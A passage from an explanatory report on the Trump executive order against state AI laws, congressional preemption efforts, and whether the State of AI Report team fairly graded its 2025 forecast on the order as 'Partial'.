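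The lack of lawsuits against the order is poor evidence that the states accept it as lawful. States have readily sued this administration over other matters. Attorneys general brought four of the five newest cases in Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases*, a list of their legal disputes with the administration, and all four date from October 2026. In one, California challenged a federal attempt to override its law on waste from propane cylinders. In November California also sued the FCC for preempting its rules on retiring copper telephone lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Audit-Ready on BEAD, California Sues FCC, Last Day to Order* (2026). The FCC had already allowed AT&T to shut down 360 facilities in the state, so California had an actual decision to challenge. No agency has yet given it an equivalent one on AI.

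### Congress could overtake the dispute

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendation on 20 March 2026, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026). The White House asked for a single federal approach to AI and limits on the rules that states can impose on developers. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360 reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium of 2025. It would probably have covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act but left in place many state rules on how employers and lenders use AI.

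Neither proposal is known to have become law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September to create a comprehensive framework immediately. A federal framework does not have to preempt state laws, since Congress can set minimum rules and let states go further.

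Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. A plain ban on state laws now looks unlikely, but a trade like the one in the June draft might still win votes from both parties. Trump could veto any bill that he thought left states too much freedom. States also keep adding laws that a federal statute would have to deal with. In late November, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators to pass new AI safety protections within 30 days, before he leaves office.

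A federal statute could leave courts with nothing to decide about the order. If Congress expressly preempted a group of state laws, judges would apply the statute, and whether a president could have done the same alone would no longer matter. Congress could also authorize the broadband condition, which would answer the objection that the Commerce Department had acted without congressional permission. Alternatively, Congress could forbid the condition, which would give the states what they would have sued for.

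A narrow statute would settle only part of the dispute. Under the June draft, for example, a state that lost a grant because of its rules for employers could still have gone to court. A state might also sue to recover money that an agency had withheld before the statute passed. But if Trump or a later president revoked the order before any agency had acted on it, states would probably have no case.

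## How was the forecast graded, and does the grade hold up?

Benaich's team graded the forecast "Partial" in October 2026. The grade fits the project's general definition of a partial, but a stricter test the team published a few months earlier points to a miss.

### The odds before and after the order

In October 2025, the known estimates of the forecast's chance of coming true were all well below 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, created Manifold markets for this and the 2025 report's nine other forecasts. He wrote down his own estimates before opening the markets so that the traders' prices would not sway him, and gave this forecast about 25%. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and both gave 35%, which he thought was high. The first traders put it at 19%, and he lowered his own estimate a little in response.

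All these odds were for the short wording, which doesn't mention a court. Mowshowitz agreed that such an order would be unconstitutional, but he thought the Supreme Court might let it stand, so he would presumably have given the Supreme Court wording much lower odds. A forecaster who saw a 30% chance of the order, and a 10% chance that the Court would then strike it down within the year, would give the whole forecast only a 3% chance.

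By 18 April 2026, four months after Trump signed the order, the price on Manifold had risen to 82%. Traders had exchanged only about 3,800 units of play money, so the price is weak evidence of informed opinion. Their comments are more useful. One trader expected, based on the forecast's wording, that Air Street Capital would see the order as fulfilling it. An automated trader called the constitutional question "debatable" but still bought at 81%. It also claimed that Colorado and other states were already challenging the order, but there is no evidence of this. Both traders were betting on how generously Benaich's team would grade the forecast rather than on how judges would rule.

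The market's rule encouraged this. Mowshowitz had promised to resolve it to yes or no according to the report's own grade, and to ask Anthropic's best model if the team gave no grade by the end of 2026. "Partial" fits neither case, because it is a grade but not a yes or a no. Mowshowitz could count anything short of a hit as a no, or he could ask the model, whose answer would probably depend on which wording he gave it. It is unclear whether the market has resolved, or how.

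### The grade and the test the team had set

Benaich (2026) announced *The State of AI Report 2026* on 8 October, one day before the forecast's twelve months ended. The explanation for the grade in its scorecard is that Trump's order targeted state AI laws "through litigation and funding pressure", and that the team had identified no matching Supreme Court ruling by publication.

Both statements are accurate, but the team did not explain whether it counted the order as a ban, or why it graded the forecast as a partial rather than a miss when there was no ruling.

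Its own essay on the forecast, written between January and July 2026, had been more specific. The State of AI Report essay described what each grade would take:

- **Hit:** the Supreme Court rules against the order or its key applications.
- **Partial:** lower courts issue injunctions, but the Supreme Court does not rule. The team wrote that this "would argue for a partial".
- **Miss:** the Task Force's lawsuits succeed, or they do not reach the Supreme Court in time.

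By 8 October there was no sign that any court had ruled on the order, and no Task Force lawsuit had reached the Supreme Court. Under this test the forecast was a miss. According to the essay, in this case "the miss is ours, and the grading note will say why". The published note gives the forecast a grade of partial and does not mention the test.

### Grading each wording

The right grade also depends on which version of the forecast the team was grading.

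| Question | Short wording | Supreme Court wording |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an executive order? | Yes, on 11 December 2025 | Yes, on 11 December 2025 |
| Was it a ban? | Partly in purpose, not in legal effect | Partly in purpose, not in legal effect |
| Was it unconstitutional? | Disputed | Condition not met, because the Court has not ruled |
| Who decides? | Whoever grades the forecast | The Supreme Court |
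| Resulting grade | Partial | Miss under the essay's test, partial under the general definition |

Under the short wording, a grader could argue for a hit, but only by treating pressure on states as a ban and accepting the critics' view of the Constitution without a court ruling. In *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, MacKenzie quoted the critic Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, who predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". This was an opponent's prediction, made on the day of a political defeat. The case that the order was a ban in practice is no stronger. Levy reported that by mid-June 2026, states including Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had passed AI laws that year.

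Grading the forecast as a miss under the short wording would be too harsh, though. Trump issued an order against state AI laws within about two months of the forecast, and whether the order is constitutional remains a serious question.

### Is "Partial" too generous?

The Supreme Court wording, which is the one on the scorecard, is the harder case. The best argument for "Partial" is the general rule on the State of AI Report's accuracy page, which defines a partial as a forecast that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". Trump's order fits that description. The order was also far from certain in October 2025, when traders and AI models gave the forecast a 19% to 35% chance, and grading it a miss would give Benaich's team no credit for anticipating the order.

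The grade is also consistent with others from the same year. Benaich's team had predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. AI risks reached the UN Security Council in September 2026, but the team could not establish that an attack had triggered an emergency debate, so it graded the forecast a partial. It graded a forecast about online shopping a miss because it could not establish that either of the forecast's two numerical thresholds had been met. The team seems to give half credit when a substantial part of a forecast comes true.

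The essay's test is also flawed because it makes the grade depend partly on the Task Force's lawsuits, which challenge state laws, not Trump's order. The essay opens by calling half of the forecast resolved, which suggests the team already gave the forecast some credit for the order.

None of this explains why the team abandoned a test it had published before grading. The essay was not part of the original forecast, but it was the most specific statement of how the team would grade the forecast. It also required judges to have at least begun to block something for a grade of "Partial". The general definition of "Partial" gives as one example a threshold that was "approached but not crossed", and a Supreme Court defeat was not close by October.

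Benaich's team also gave a partial to its forecast that local opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 elections. Opposition had become a campaign issue, but the elections were in November, so nobody could know in October whether it had changed a result. The twelve months for the forecast about Trump's order, however, were almost over, and the required ruling had not come.

The team has also been strict about deadlines in other forecasts. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It graded that prediction a miss in 2019 and kept the grade, although chips were at the center of US export controls by 2022. "A one-year clock punishes calls that are early, and it should," the team wrote on the accuracy page. If the Supreme Court rules against Trump's order in 2028, the same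 principle would make the 2025 forecast early, and therefore a miss.

On balance, a miss is the better grade under the Supreme Court wording, because there was no ruling. "Partial" is fair under the short wording and reasonably describes what happened. But Benaich's team put the stricter Supreme Court wording on its scorecard and should have graded the forecast against it.

### The grade in the project's record

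In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) counted two hits, five partials and three misses among the ten forecasts from 2025. The hits were the forecasts that a major lab would return to open models to win over the US administration and that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard.

The team counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts graded since 2018. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its forecasts concern unlikely events, and the low odds on the order support that.

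With half credit for partly correct forecasts, regrading this one as a miss would lower the 2025 score from 45% to 40%. The overall score would fall by less than a percentage point and still round to 57%, so the team had little to gain from grading the forecast generously.

Partials matter more for the 2025 forecasts as a group. The team had given only eight partials among its first 59 grades, then gave five among the next ten. Counting only full hits, 2025 was its worst year, at 20%. In October 2025, GPT-5-Pro and Claude Sonnet separately gave the ten forecasts odds that add up to 3.4 and 2.5 expected hits, respectively. The team's two full hits fall short of both totals, but its score exceeds both, at 4.5, if each partial counts as half a hit. The increase in partials could mean that the team became more lenient or that it became more careful about awarding full hits. In several of the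 2025 notes, the team withheld full credit because it could not establish one particular detail.

### Can the team grade itself?

Benaich's team grades its own forecasts and acknowledges that this is a problem. On its accuracy page, the team advises readers to "treat partials with appropriate suspicion" and gives a reason for every grade so that others can disagree. Few forecasters do this much. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 edition on DeepLearning.AI's website, also noted that Benaich acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest. Those seem unlikely to affect a grade on state AI laws, and the more obvious incentive to grade generously is that a forecaster wants a good record.

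The team has not separated partials from misses consistently. Two of the 2023 forecasts had not come true when the team graded them, and they received different grades for practically the same published reason. The forecast that someone would spend over $1 billion to train a single model got a miss, with the note "Not quite yet — let's give it another year." The forecast that a generative AI media company would be investigated for misuse during the 2024 US election campaign got a partial, with the note "Not yet, but there's still time."

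Outside readers had nevertheless praised the team for being hard on itself. Mowshowitz called the 2025 edition's grading of the 2024 forecasts "tough but fair", and it made him confident enough to settle his markets by the team's grades. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, thought that several of the "no" grades were borderline and that the team could have claimed seven or eight out of ten instead of five.

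Two of those grades now look more lenient than they did in October 2025, when Mowshowitz reported both as "No". One was for the forecast that a foreign state would invest at least $10 billion in a large US AI lab and prompt a national security review. The other was for the forecast that the EU would apply its AI Act more gently than expected. The scorecard now lists both as "Partial" with no note of a change, although the accuracy page states that "verdicts are never quietly revised".

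This doesn't prove that the team revised the grades, because Mowshowitz may have shortened a more qualified grade to "No". The score of 5/10 in Benaich's 2025 launch newsletter doesn't settle it either, because the scorecard still shows five full hits for that year. Any change came before the team judged the 2025 forecasts, since the State of AI Report's July 2026 summary already counted eight partials through the 2024 edition, including these two. With half credit for partials, a change would have raised the 2024 score from 50% to 60%. It would also have removed some of the strictness that Mowshowitz and Ó hÉigeartaigh admired.

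### Two questions with outside judges

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, settles its questions itself, so forecasters don't grade their own predictions. On 26 December 2025 it opened two questions prompted by Trump's order. In each, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a court would stop a state from enforcing any part of its law. *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) covered California's SB 53, and *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal* (2025) covered New York's RAISE Act.

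Under the rules, a temporary restraining order, a declaration that one provision was invalid, or a settlement that prevented enforcement was enough. This standard was much easier to meet than one requiring a Supreme Court ruling, and it concerned the state laws, not the order.

In February 2026 the crowd gave the California question a 72.4% chance of a "yes", up 13 points in a month. The question probably resolved to "no". There is no sign that a court blocked any part of SB 53, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), last updated twelve days after the deadline, still treated California's law as part of the country's regulation of frontier AI. Forecasters seem to have expected the Task Force to challenge SB 53 quickly, but the Justice Department's first known case was against Colorado's law.

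The New York question stood at 50% on its opening day, which is weak evidence of what forecasters thought. It probably resolved to "no" as well. On 17 November, three days after the deadline, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so companies had less reason to ask for an urgent ruling before the question closed.

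According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, a federal district court denied xAI's request for an injunction against a different California AI law, which requires companies to disclose what is in their training data. California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision.
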